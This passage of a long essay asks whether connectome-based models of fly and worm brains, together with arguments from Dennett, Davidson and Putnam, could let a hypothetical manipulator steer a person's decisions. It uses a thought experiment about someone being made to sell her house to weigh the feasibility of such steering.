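Lappalainen and colleagues dealt with the unknown cell properties differently in their model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, which has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of one type share the same properties, and that synapses between any two given types have the same strength, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They then assumed that the circuit's job is to detect motion and, without using any recordings of neural activity, had a computer adjust these numbers until the network could detect motion in video clips.

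Some neurons in the fly's eye respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Experiments had already shown which change 32 types of neuron respond to, and the typical prediction across Lappalainen and colleagues' models was right for all 32. The models also identified the two families of neurons that respond to motion in a particular direction. The researchers found that their predictions agreed well overall with 26 earlier studies.

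The researchers also left out parts of their method to see which ones mattered. With the full wiring but random cell properties, the model still predicted responses to brightness well but responses to direction poorly. With the task but only a rough map of which cell types connect to which, it predicted both poorly. To predict both well, the model therefore needed detailed wiring and an assumption about what the circuit is for.

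Even wiring and task together did not fully determine how the simulated neurons behaved. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task. In some models, a neuron called T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in the fly, while in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The upward group made the smallest errors on the task, but the downward group's average error was less than half a percent larger. A single measurement of T4c's preferred direction in the fly would have been enough to identify the correct group and to determine the properties of two of the neurons that feed into T4c.

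Motion detection is an unusually convenient case because biologists had good reason to think they knew the task. Choosing a task to train a model of someone's frontal lobe on is much harder.

### Fifteen pathways

The most ambitious test so far is *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, a preprint from October 2026 by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues. They turned the female map that includes the nerve cord into a network of 172,433 units, keeping all of Shiu and colleagues' parameters and fitting no new ones. Because the network runs from the senses to the neurons that move the legs, they could look for whole behaviours in it.

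Before putting the network in a body, the researchers tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew. They wrote down the criteria for success before each test. A pathway had to carry a signal to its target, and stop doing so when they shuffled the wiring but kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections. It also had to meet a criterion based on the behaviour of real flies.

Seven of the fifteen tests passed, and the other eight failed or passed only in part. In the tests that passed, sugar activated the proboscis and bitter suppressed it. Neurons that detect looming objects activated the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers an emergency take-off, in two versions of the test. Two types of steering neuron sent more drive to the legs on their own side, and a grooming command reached the front legs.

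| Neurons driven | Role in the fly | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Giant fibre | Triggers take-off | Did not fire the take-off motor neuron, because the map omits the electrical synapses between them |
| DNa01 | Steers | Acted as steering requires only with background activity, and only from the left |
| DNp09 | Starts forward walking, or freezing in some states | Had an effect only with background activity, and reduced leg drive |
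| MDN | Starts backward walking | Reached the legs, but the model cannot represent walking direction |
| Sugar sensors on the legs | Extend the proboscis | No response; the pathway supplies 0.02 percent of the motor neuron's input |
| LC4, without other looming detectors | Helps trigger escape | No response at the standard strength, but a response at twice that strength |
| LC16 | Triggers retreat | No signal reached the legs at any strength |
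| LC10a | Guides courtship | Carried a signal, but so did the shuffled wiring |

Most of these failures come from something the model lacks. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand to stand in for the missing electrical synapse, the giant fibre fired its motor neuron. Steering neurons in a real fly work partly by shortening the strides on one side, which the model cannot reproduce because its leg neurons are already silent. The leg sensors have too few synapses on the route to MN9. In this model, a pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of its target's input. It is less clear why LC16 failed, though in the fly it acts through MDN.

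The seven passes also need qualification. The two steering types passed because they increased drive to the legs on the stimulated side. In the simulated body, this makes those legs take larger steps, which turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The sugar result was also weak. Shiu and colleagues had set the synaptic strength so that a sugar signal of 100 spikes a second would drive MN9 hard, but on the new map MN9 stayed silent at that rate and fired only about twice a second when the signal was doubled. The two maps come from different flies and different methods of counting synapses, so a synaptic strength that suits one may not suit the other. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron random background input of as little as two pulses a second, the sugar response no longer met the criterion.

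### A simulated fly looking for odours

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated fly body and let it walk through nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 odour sources. Every 50 milliseconds, the program converted the odour and the view into firing in the sensory neurons, ran the network, and converted the output into movement. Twenty simulated flies, each with its own random input, reached an average of 95 percent of the sources. With shuffled wiring, they reached 18 percent. A random walk at the same speed would have reached about 7 percent.

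The connectome supplied only part of what the simulated fly needed to find food. The network determined whether the fly turned towards the odour or away from it, and how sharply. Its leg neurons only adjusted the size of the steps, while the walking rhythm came from a controller in the body model. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the left and right of the head to work out which way to turn.

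Minnick and colleagues expressed this decision as a single number, the valence, calculated from the output neurons of the mushroom body, a learning centre in the insect brain. Some of these neurons promote approach and others avoidance. The valence is the difference between the two groups' firing, scaled so that the intact network scores about 1.4. In the shuffled network, the odour signal hardly reached the mushroom body, and the valence fell to 0.11.

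A further experiment shows that the odour search required little else. Minnick and colleagues silenced the mushroom body, and the fly no longer reached any of the three sources in a test arena. They then fixed the valence at 1.44 by hand, and all 20 flies reached all three. A constant of 0.7 worked equally well. Even most of the flies with shuffled wiring reached every source once the valence was fixed. The comparison between 95 and 18 percent is therefore good evidence that the real wiring, unlike the shuffled wiring, carries an odour signal through several layers of neurons to the right place, but it isn't evidence that the connectome computes a route.

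In another test, Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands from successful runs and replayed them in a fly that began facing 30 degrees to one side. That fly reached 2 percent of the sources, while a fly that began with the same rotation but could use its senses reached 94 percent. This result doesn't depend on where the commands came from, so a manipulator who worked out the right sequence of movements in advance would have the same problem if the subject were standing at a slightly different angle.

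In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) ran the wiring of the fly larva as a simplified network and compared it with 1,000 versions that kept each neuron's number of connections but changed its partners. Rewiring hardly changed the overall strength and variety of the response. But when only a few input neurons were active, the real wiring confined the activity to a fifth of the network, while the rewired versions spread it over about two thirds. The study used no measurements of living larvae. If the model is right, the exact wiring matters mostly for where a signal goes, which somebody trying to reach particular neurons needs to know.

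### Turning approach into avoidance

Minnick and colleagues came closest to manipulation in a learning experiment, where they changed the network to make the simulated fly avoid an odour it normally approaches. A real fly learns to avoid an odour paired with something unpleasant because dopamine weakens certain synapses onto the mushroom body's output neurons. Minnick and colleagues added a rule for 8,377 connections of this kind, weakening each one whenever a reinforcement signal was on and the neurons on both sides were active.

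Before training, every fly reached the odour source, but after six training episodes of six seconds each, none of the 20 did. The valence had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33, and the flies turned away.

In the original network, however, the simulated flies had not learned anything about the odour. When Minnick and colleagues gave the reinforcement signal with no odour present, the flies turned away from the source just as reliably afterwards. In a real fly, a given odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent odours in the mushroom body. In the model, 68 percent responded to either of two test odours, mostly the same cells each time, and once active they kept firing after the odour had gone. The learning rule therefore had active cells to weaken whether or not an odour was present.

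The cause was a loop of excitation in the antennal lobe, where smell signals first arrive. A class of 105 neurons there excites its neighbours. In real flies it does this largely through electrical synapses, but the model has none of these and treats the cells' chemical synapses as excitatory at full strength. Minnick and colleagues reduced these cells' output to 15 percent of its original value, which brought the response to a typical test odour into the range found in flies. In the rescaled network, all 20 simulated flies avoided the odour after it was paired with reinforcement, and all 20 still approached it after reinforcement alone.

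The odour-finding results came from the network without rescaling. The reversal occurred in both versions, but only the rescaled network learned it from the pairing of odour and reinforcement. Rescaling also made the effect of training more specific to the trained odour. In a separate test outside the body, training the network without rescaling on one odour reduced its response to a second odour by the same amount, even if the two had no receptors in common. In the rescaled network, the response to a second odour with no shared receptors fell by only 13 to 28 percent as much as the response to the trained odour.

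This demonstrates real but limited control. The modellers specified a behaviour, changed a known set of connections, and got the behaviour. They knew which connections to change because biologists had spent decades studying how flies learn about smells. They used the neurons' transmitters and experiments on living flies to work out which output neurons promote approach. The final step, turning away when the valence is negative, was part of the hand-written rule. When they instead calculated the valence by adding up all the output neurons, and let reinforcement weaken every connection of this kind, 19 of 20 trained simulated flies still walked to the odour.

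### Measuring what the map leaves out

A modeller can also measure the missing quantities instead of assuming them. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose doing this for the whole fly brain in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*. They define an effectome as a table of how strongly each neuron's activity changes the activity of every other neuron.

Recording a brain at rest is not enough to fill in the table. If neurons X and Y rise and fall together, X may be driving Y, or some third neuron may be driving both. The proposal is to make X sensitive to light and stimulate it with a laser that flickers at random. Nothing in the brain influences the flicker, and the flicker affects Y only through X. In the simplest case, the effect of X on Y is

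effect = cov(laser, Y) / cov(laser, X)

where cov, short for covariance, measures how far two quantities vary together. If X and Y only share a common driver, Y will be unrelated to the laser and the estimated effect will be close to zero.

A fly brain has more than ten billion pairs of neurons, far too many to measure from scratch. Pospisil and colleagues use the connectome to reduce the amount of measurement needed. Only about 0.01 percent of pairs share a synapse, so their method begins by assuming that one neuron's effect on another is proportional to the number of synapses between them, with the appropriate sign, and close to zero where there are none. It then uses measurements to correct these guesses. In simulations, this reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data. They also calculate that the strongest patterns of activity in the fly brain involve fairly small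 groups of neurons, so experimenters could study one group at a time.

The method is weakest at detecting signals that travel without synapses, because it starts from a strong initial assumption that unconnected neurons don't affect each other. Enough data would still reveal a case like the worm's RID neuron, which acts through peptides, but more slowly than any other kind of effect. The method also treats the brain as a linear system, in which doubling an input doubles its effect, though Pospisil and colleagues note that the effects probably change with the animal's state. They have tested the approach only on simulated brains.

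In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a group of just 148 neurons is also enough to produce a walking rhythm in one published simulator. When they changed the task, their search selected a largely different set of optional neurons. They stress that these results come from a simulator and may not hold for a fly.

### The worm, still

Emulating an animal means building a computer model that reproduces that particular animal's neural activity closely enough to behave as it does. Nobody appears to have done this even for the worm, which ought to have been the first animal emulated because it has only 302 neurons and its wiring diagram is forty years old. OpenWorm, a public collaboration, has worked on a simulation of the whole animal for more than a decade. BAAIWorm, a model published in 2024, connects 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body and reproduces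 the zigzag path that worms take towards food. But it represents a typical worm rather than a particular one, and includes less than half of the nervous system.

In 2023 Gal Haspel and a large group of neuroscientists proposed a coordinated effort to measure how every neuron in the worm turns its inputs into output. Experimenters would use light to stimulate and record neurons in a very large number of experiments, then train a model on the combined results. The measurements would supply part of what a wiring diagram omits, including the thresholds. The plan relies on worms being similar enough for data from many of them to be combined. Like the original wiring diagram, the resulting model would therefore describe the species rather than a particular worm.

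Lifelike behaviour is also weak evidence that an emulation is good. Minnick and colleagues describe an experiment in which another team connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body through a decoder, a program that translated the worm's neural activity into leg movements. The team trained the decoder to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the walking must have come from the training.

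### Copying without understanding

Whether these obstacles are temporary depends partly on whether researchers can copy a brain without understanding it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has argued that such an attempt would fail. The case for this view is that every model leaves things out, and the modeller has to know which omissions are harmless. If a copy of a brain behaves wrongly, the fault could lie in any of thousands of simplifications, and it would be hard to find without knowing what each circuit is supposed to do.

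People who favour direct emulation reply that it requires only an understanding of the brain's low-level workings. In a 2008 roadmap for emulating whole brains, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that a modeller needs a database of the brain's low-level details and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They argue that if those are right, the high-level behaviour will follow, even if nobody can explain it. Similarly, a programmer can copy software on to a new machine and run it without knowing how it works.

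The fly models partly support both the emulators and Byrnes. When the giant fibre failed to trigger a take-off, adding one connection on each side fixed the problem without any theory of escape, which favours the emulators. But Minnick and colleagues noticed the failure, and knew where to add the connection, because biologists had already worked out what the giant fibre does. The runaway loop in the antennal lobe supports Byrnes more strongly. The uncorrected network still found nearly all the odours, so its behaviour did not reveal that its smell signals were badly wrong. The error was discovered because researchers had recorded Kenyon cells in living flies and knew how many should respond.

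The emulators could answer that those recordings are also just low-level measurements, and that thorough recording would catch such errors without anyone knowing what the Kenyon cells are for. This seems right for a fly, because experimenters can stimulate almost any type of neuron and repeat the test in hundreds of similar animals. It is less convincing for a single human brain, because a manipulator who wanted to test interventions on the copy would need it to respond correctly to inputs the original had never received, and would have no recordings to check those responses against.

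## Translating a thought or an action into a state of neurons

Suppose the emulators succeed, and the manipulator has a running copy of a woman's brain that correctly predicts the firing of every neuron in it. He has been ordered to make her decide to sell her house. The copy contains voltages, synapses and spikes, but nothing in it is labelled "decision to sell the house". Before he can steer her brain towards that decision, he has to know which of its possible states would count as making it. The reductionist's second claim is that the order specifies such a state, or a family of them.

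### Neural goals and psychological goals

Medaglia, Zurn and colleagues (2016), in *Mind Control as a Guide for the Mind*, distinguish two kinds of goal for an intervention. A neural control goal is to change the brain's pattern of activity to a different one. A psychological control goal is to change how a person thinks, feels or behaves. Psychological goals presumably depend on neural states, but people can have them without knowing any neuroscience. Doctors, for example, want to relieve depression because of its effects on patients' lives, and the brain activity that accompanies it matters to them only because of those effects.

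Treating Parkinson's disease with an implanted electrode involves both a neural goal and a behavioral one. The electrode passes current into the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement. The current is meant to produce a certain pattern of activity there, which engineers often describe by its frequencies. This pattern is worth producing only because it goes with normal movement, which is what the patient wants.

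To turn "decide to sell the house" into a neural goal, a manipulator needs a mapping between mental descriptions and neural states, which Medaglia and colleagues call currently incomplete. Neurons might represent a wine glass by how fast they fire, how soon they fire after the glass comes into view, the intervals between their spikes, or their timing relative to a background rhythm. A record of every spike would not by itself show which of these the brain uses. It is also unclear whether a thought depends only on the present state of the neurons or also on the states that led to it. People use different mental strategies for the same task, so a mapping that fits one person may not fit another. Doctors may also be able to identify the neural state they want a patient to leave without knowing which state should replace it.

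A connectome does not contain a mapping between thoughts or actions and states of neurons. Further physical measurements may not supply one either, because each adds detail about neurons, while the mapping has to connect neurons with descriptions such as "wants to live somewhere smaller".

When doctors treat depression by stimulating the brain with magnetic pulses, they usually judge the treatment by whether the patient's mood improves, not by measuring her neurons. Medaglia and colleagues point out that a psychological goal can be approached this way even if nobody knows the neural code. A manipulator with a running copy of a brain could try something similar, altering the copy until it announces that it has decided to sell. He would need a way to recognise success, but not a translation of the decision into neural states. However, a particular decision is a much narrower target than relief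 from depression, where any clear improvement counts, and announcing a decision is not enough to show that somebody has made it.

### Reading a code and writing in it

Seung's proposed dictionary, from patterns of activity to thoughts, would be far more useful if the brain's code followed a rule. Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, explains why with a row of nine light bulbs. Each bulb can be on or off, so the row has 2⁹ = 512 patterns, enough to represent the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, an observer who works out the rule can read patterns he has never seen. Randomly assigned numbers would let the bulbs carry just as much information, but an observer who had learned 500 of the pairs still couldn't tell which number each of the other twelve patterns represents.

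A manipulator who has recorded a woman's brain during many ordinary thoughts is in this observer's position. He may be able to work out the pattern for a thought she has never had if her code is systematic, but not if it is partly arbitrary. Dennett thinks some parts of the brain obviously use codes without a general rule, for narrow purposes, and leaves open whether thought as a whole could work like that.

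Even a correct dictionary might let someone read a brain's state without being able to control it. Dennett describes neurons in the locust whose firing accurately carries information about the position of the wings. When experimenters replaced this signal with random input, the locust's flight did not suffer, so the insect apparently makes no use of it. Writing a false wing position into these neurons would therefore change nothing. Similarly, a pattern that always accompanies a decision to sell might be a by-product of the decision, in which case producing it artificially would not make anyone sell.

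### An older brother in Cleveland

Suppose the brain does store beliefs as something like sentences, and a surgeon can read them and write new ones. Dennett asks what would happen if the surgeon added a single false belief. He gives the fullest version of the case in a later essay, which he reprinted in *Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981).

Tom is an only child. The surgeon writes "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into his brain and changes nothing else. At a party, another guest asks Tom if he is an only child. Tom replies that he has an older brother in Cleveland, and the guest asks for the brother's name.

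Tom searches his memory for a brother's name, a face or shared experiences and finds none, because the surgeon has not supplied any. He remembers growing up without a brother. If he can still reason normally, he sees that the new belief conflicts with many old ones and that nothing supports it, so he gives it up and wonders aloud why he said such a thing.

The surgeon could try to protect the belief by damaging Tom's ability to notice contradictions, or to mind them. Tom might then insist, "I know I am an only child and have an older brother living in Cleveland." He could say nothing else about this brother, and he presumably wouldn't think of visiting him on a trip to Ohio. Dennett denies that the surgeon has given Tom a belief here either. People use their beliefs to draw conclusions and decide what to do, but Tom's new state only makes him repeat a sentence.

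The remaining option is to make the rest of Tom's mind agree with the belief. The surgeon adds a name, Sam, and memories of childhood incidents, and removes the memories that conflict with them. Tom can now answer questions, and he may go a long time before anything seems wrong. But he can still encounter outside evidence. His mother will deny having had another son, and her photograph albums will support her. Unless the surgeon adds still more false beliefs to explain this away, Tom will eventually have to weigh the new belief against the evidence, and he will probably give the belief up.

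Tom's brain might do some of this work itself. The philosopher Joan Straumanis suggested to Dennett that Tom could unconsciously invent beliefs to support the implanted one. In the talk *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett imagines a patient who, when asked for the name, makes up a taxi driver called Alfonso with a wife and two children. This would save the surgeon a lot of work, but he would lose control of the result. A manipulator who wants Tom to lend his brother money might fail if Tom invented a bitter quarrel between them.

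### How large the rewriting job is

Dennett concludes that nobody could implant one belief without also implanting many others, perhaps indefinitely many. This is holism about belief, the view that a state counts as a particular belief only because of its connections with other beliefs. If he is right, an order such as "make Tom believe he has a brother, and change nothing else in his mind" is logically defective, because no lasting state of a rational Tom fits it. An order that allows the rest of Tom's mind to change does not have this defect, and Dennett does not rule out implanting a belief that way.

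The surgeon wouldn't have to insert each of the indefinitely many beliefs that go with a new one. Anyone who knows what salt is also believes that it is not green, that it is good on potatoes and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. Such beliefs seem to have no end, and as Dennett observes, a brain doesn't have room to store an endless list of sentences. It must derive most of these beliefs from a smaller stock as it needs them. Once Tom believes that Sam lives in Cleveland, he can work out for himself that Sam doesn't live in Venezuela.

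The surgeon's job is therefore large but finite. He has to change the memories and assumptions that conflict with the new belief, and Tom will work out the other beliefs that follow from it. But Dennett also argues that the brain's means of working out new beliefs cannot consist entirely of stored sentences. If it did, the brain would need more stored sentences to specify which ones to use, and still more to specify how to use those, without end. Some of what Tom knows must lie in the way his brain operates, so the surgeon may find no separate item to edit.

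A stored sentence is also not always a belief. Dennett remembers a line from Chekhov's *Three Sisters* that says Balzac was married in Berditchev. He would offer it if someone paid him for an answer, but he does not count it among his beliefs. A surgeon who found the sentence in his brain could easily mistake it for a belief.

It may be easier to make a woman decide to sell her house than to make her believe in an imaginary brother. If the manipulator implants only the intention to sell, she will look for her reasons and probably drop the idea if she finds none. But she may already have some, such as worry about the stairs or the price her neighbours got for their house. A manipulator who makes these reasons a little more prominent does not have to invent a past for her. Dennett similarly imagines a surgeon who makes hardened criminals honest. If the surgeon leaves their rationality intact,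 Dennett says, the operation is closer to planting a suggestion and removing the prejudices that stood in its way than to implanting a belief.

### Davidson's argument against strict laws

A manipulator who could learn a general law connecting neural states with decisions would not have to examine each mind in this detail. In his 1970 essay *Mental Events*, Davidson argues from three premises that there are no strict laws of this kind, even though every decision is a physical event.

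1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones. For example, deciding to scratch your head makes your arm rise, and rain makes you believe that it is raining.
2. Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two of them. A strict law is one without exceptions.
3. No strict law can predict or explain mental events described in mental terms.

The first two premises seem to require the laws that the third rules out. Davidson removes the conflict by distinguishing events from their descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* illustrates this with a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day caused the bridge to collapse. But no law of nature connects newsworthiness with collapsing bridges. The law that covers the collapse has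 to describe the same explosion in another way.

Likewise, if a decision makes an arm rise, some strict law must cover the two events, and by the third premise that law cannot describe the decision as a decision. Davidson thinks that only physics could provide strict laws, so the decision must also have a physical description and is therefore a physical event. He calls this position anomalous monism. It is monist because it holds that mental events are physical, and anomalous because it holds that no strict laws connect their mental and physical descriptions.

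The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Davidson supports by considering how to define a belief without mental terms. For example, we could say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when asked. This works only if he understands English and means his "Yes" as an answer, and each condition we add to repair the definition is itself mental. Similarly, a woman's phone call to an estate agent doesn't show that she has decided to sell if she is simply curious about the price. Davidson says that beliefs and desires affect behaviour only together with further beliefs and desires, "without limit".

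Davidson also argues that, to work out what people think, we look for an interpretation that makes them mostly consistent and sensible, and we revise it as they say and do more. Physicists don't apply this standard to particles. He concludes that mental and physical descriptions depend on different kinds of evidence, so no strict laws can connect them.

This is suggestive but, as Davidson admits, falls short of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that holism doesn't explain why the list of extra conditions could never end, and that Davidson later accepted that all systems of measurement, including those of physics, are holistic.

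The main objection uses supervenience, which Davidson accepts. Let P₁ be the complete physical description of some decision, and M₁ its mental description. Given supervenience, M₁ is true of every event that fits P₁. That looks like a strict law, P₁ → M₁. If other physical states go with the same mental state, they add more laws, such as P₂ → M₁. Some of Davidson's defenders reply that such laws would be too detailed to use, since the same complete state is unlikely to occur twice. But a strict law about striking matches would also have to list everything that might interfere. Davidson suggested that the mental depends on the physical only "other things being equal". This would make his position consistent, but the dependence may be weaker than most physicalists want.

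The objection seems right that some exceptionless connections exist if the mental supervenes on the physical in the usual sense. But these connections are of little use to a manipulator. To learn that physical state P₁ goes with deciding to sell, he would already have to know that somebody in exactly that state had decided to sell.

Davidson allows that for each mental description there may be a physical description true of exactly the same events, though he expects it to be a long and uninstructive list of alternatives. A manipulator could use such a list, but only with a reason to trust it in new cases. A list of the neural states in which people have decided to sell houses covers only past decisions. Without a law connecting those states to the decision, the manipulator can't tell from the list which other states would also count.

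If Davidson is right, the manipulator has no guarantee of a method that always works. He can still use rough generalisations, which Davidson accepts and estate agents and psychiatrists use every day.

### One decision, many physical forms

Another obstacle to a general recipe is multiple realizability, the possibility that one kind of mental state takes many physical forms. Dennett points out that a grandfather clock, a digital watch and a sundial share the function of telling time, though no physical feature common to all three explains why they can all show ten o'clock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the argument about minds to Hilary Putnam, who observed in 1967 that mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, despite having very different nervous systems. If they do, pain cannot be identical with any one kind of brain state.

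The same action can also be carried out in many physical ways. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described an American pedestrian who sees a car accident, hurries to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict that she will dial another 1, whichever finger she uses and however she learned the number. A description of her nerves and muscles would cover one way of making the call, but would leave out what it has in common with the others.

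Some philosophers responded by making the identities local. David Lewis compared the problem to a lottery. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03 and that it is 61 look inconsistent until someone adds that 03 won this week and 61 last week. In the same way, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim gave such claims a general form:

Among creatures whose nervous systems have structure S, mental state M occurs whenever physical state P does, and never without it.

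The manipulator wants to influence one woman, so his method doesn't have to work on an octopus. Scientists also use identities that hold only for one kind of system without difficulty. For example, engineers can heat both gases and plasmas, even though temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a plasma.

It is harder to say how specific the recipe must be. Brains change with learning, injury and age, and the same mental function can come to depend on different neurons in one person. The structure S might have to be this woman's brain this month, and a recipe based on last year's recordings might no longer work. The philosopher Terence Horgan went further, suggesting that a single brain at a single moment might realise the same belief in several very different ways. As with degeneracy in the crab's circuits, this partly helps a manipulator, who needs to produce the belief in only one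 of those ways. But it makes success harder to recognise, because the brain could reach the decision in a form he has never recorded.

Nobody has shown that mental states vary this much. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that recent critics doubt whether multiple realizability is as widespread as philosophers have assumed. Neuroscientists routinely study one species to learn about another, which would make little sense if the mechanisms had nothing in common. Much of the translation might therefore carry over from one person to another, though individual differences would still have to be measured.

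### Identical brains, different beliefs

The arguments so far leave open the possibility that a manipulator who knew everything about a woman's brain would have all the facts that determine what she thinks. Externalists deny that he would, because they hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.

In 1975, Putnam argued for an externalist view of meaning by imagining Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have brains that match in every relevant respect (the example ignores the fact that brains contain water). Both say, "Water is good to drink." The Earth man is talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ, although neither could tell the liquids apart. Many philosophers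 conclude that the two men's beliefs differ in the same way.

In 1979 Tyler Burge extended the argument from chemistry to language. A man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community whose doctors also use the word "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. In that community the man's remark would be true, and the belief it expresses would not be about arthritis as we understand it. The two beliefs differ because other people use a word differently, though nothing in the man's head is different. Critics reply that the first man misunderstands the word, and that his beliefs involve his own private notion in both communities.

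If the externalists are right, the full physical state of a brain does not fix everything its owner believes. A physicalist can accept this and say that the brain, its surroundings and its history together fix the mental facts. A target specified only in terms of neurons can therefore leave out part of the thought or action the manipulator wants to produce. If a perfect duplicate of the woman lived in a replica of her house in another town, the same neural state in the duplicate would be a decision to sell the replica.

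Externalism usually matters less in practice than it might seem. The manipulator is working on a woman who already owns the house and has lived in it for years. Living there has connected her thoughts to the right building, so he only has to change what she thinks about it. Externalism is a greater problem when he is asked to create a belief about something the person has no connection to. If Tom has never had any contact, even indirect, with a particular real man called Sam, no surgery on Tom's brain could give him a belief about Sam. The surgeon could at most make Tom talk as if he had one, unless the surgeon's own knowledge of Sam counts as the necessary contact.

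Such differences also affect behaviour less than they affect belief. The man on Earth and his double both reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and their arms move in the same way.

### Could someone deduce the mind from the physics?

Suppose the manipulator knows every physical fact about the woman and her surroundings and has unlimited time to calculate. Even physicalists disagree about whether he could work out what she is thinking from this alone.

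Some physicalists believe that a manipulator who knew all the physical facts could deduce the mental ones. Frank Jackson defended this view in 1998 by comparing mental facts with facts about water. From a full physical description of the Earth, one can learn that H₂O covers most of the planet and is the stuff that falls as rain and fills the lakes. Anyone who understands the word "water" can then conclude, without further evidence, that water covers most of the Earth. If mental words work in the same way, someone who understood "deciding" and knew all the physical facts could deduce who had decided what. The manipulator could then solve the translation problem by computation, though possibly an enormous amount of it.

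Other physicalists think that mental facts are physical but deny that anyone could deduce them. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that even the identity of water with H₂O doesn't follow from physics and the meanings of words. Scientists accept this identity partly because it gives the simplest account of the evidence. Much of the dispute concerns conscious experience. Jackson had earlier imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Dualists conclude that some facts are not physical. Physicalists who deny deducibility reply that she already knew the physical fact and has now met it in a new way.

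If mental facts cannot be deduced from physical ones, no amount of physical information or computation would give the manipulator a translation. He could probably overcome much of this logical difficulty fairly easily by recording people's brains and asking them what they are thinking, which would give him some observed links between neural and mental states. Davidson also denies that anyone could predict mental events, described as such, merely by knowing the whole physical history of the world. But on his view, collecting more links would never produce a strict law.

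Dennett offers a way to interpret a mind without deducing anything from physics. Someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move by tracing the current through its circuits or by reading its program, but it is usually far easier to ask what a sensible player would do in its position. Dennett calls this last approach the intentional stance. He holds that someone has a belief if attributing it to them systematically helps to predict what they do. A manipulator could apply this test to his running copy by questioning it, offering it different prices, and telling it that the roof leaks, to see whether it responds like somebody who has decided to sell. Passing would be much better evidence of that decision than a single announcement.

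The test may not always have a definite result. Dennett discusses an art critic, Sam, who praises his son's paintings. Sam may sincerely think they are good, or he may know they are bad and be deceiving himself out of love. If both accounts explain everything he says and does equally well, Dennett doubts that there is any fact about which is true. Other philosophers think there must be a hidden fact. If Dennett is right, an order to make a father "really believe, deep down" that his son has talent may not correspond to any definite set of neural states, whereas an order to make him praise the paintings in public would.

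### Lifting a finger

Most of these difficulties disappear if the manipulator only wants a bodily movement. Particular motor neurons contract the muscles that bend the woman's right index finger, and a map that extended to the muscles would show which neurons those are. To bend the finger, he needs a burst of firing in those neurons. He doesn't need to know what she believes, what language she speaks or which planet she lives on. He still has to get the strength and timing right and allow for the position of her hand.

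A finger movement is easier to translate into a state of neurons than a decision to sell a house, because a few muscles define the movement, while the decision depends on its connections with much of what a person believes and wants. Both are physical processes. Medaglia and colleagues suggest that the line between motor and cognitive processes may just reflect how researchers have divided up the subject, and they mention that stimulating a single site in patients with Parkinson's disease can improve their movement while making them more impulsive.

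Producing a movement is easier than producing an action, but it also achieves less. A hand can move through the air because its owner is waving or swatting a fly, or because a muscle has twitched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Davidson's account, the movement is an action only if beliefs and desires that make sense of it also cause it in the right way. He doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is. Dennett gives an example of the wrong way. If someone creeps up behind you and shouts "Flinch, please!" in your ear, you will flinch, but you will not have obeyed the request.

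Likewise, if the manipulator drives the woman's motor neurons so that her hand signs a contract of sale, he gets a signature without her deciding to sell. For a given pen, table and posture, the order "sign here" would have a fairly short translation into a state of neurons. That may be enough if he only needs the signature, but if he needs her to defend the sale to her husband the next morning, he has to change what she believes and wants.

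## Whether a known network can be steered to a chosen state

Suppose the manipulator has solved the translation problem and knows exactly which pattern of activity would amount to the woman's decision to sell her house. The reductionist's third claim is that some input would take her brain from its current state to that one.

Control theory, a branch of engineering and mathematics, studies how to influence a system by choosing its inputs. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) lists three things that control usually requires: an accurate map of the network, a quantitative description of how each part behaves over time, and a way to influence some of the parts. A connectome provides only the map. To isolate the third requirement, suppose the manipulator also knows how every part behaves and can predict the effect of any input. He may still be unable to reach the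 state he wants through the neurons he can influence.

### A network as an equation

Much of the theory makes the same simplification as Pospisil and colleagues and treats the network as linear:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) is the state of the network at time step t, a list of one number for each of its n neurons, which might be how far the neuron's firing rate is above or below its resting level. A is an n-by-n table. The entry in row i and column j shows how much neuron j's present value adds to neuron i's next value, and it is zero if j has no connection to i. The diagonal entries show how much of its own value each neuron carries over. u(t) is the set of inputs the manipulator supplies at step t, and B records which neurons each input reaches.

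A network is controllable if inputs at the available points can move it from any state to any other. The engineer Rudolf Kalman devised the standard test, which Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2018), in *Warnings and caveats in brain controllability*, apply to brains. It uses the matrix

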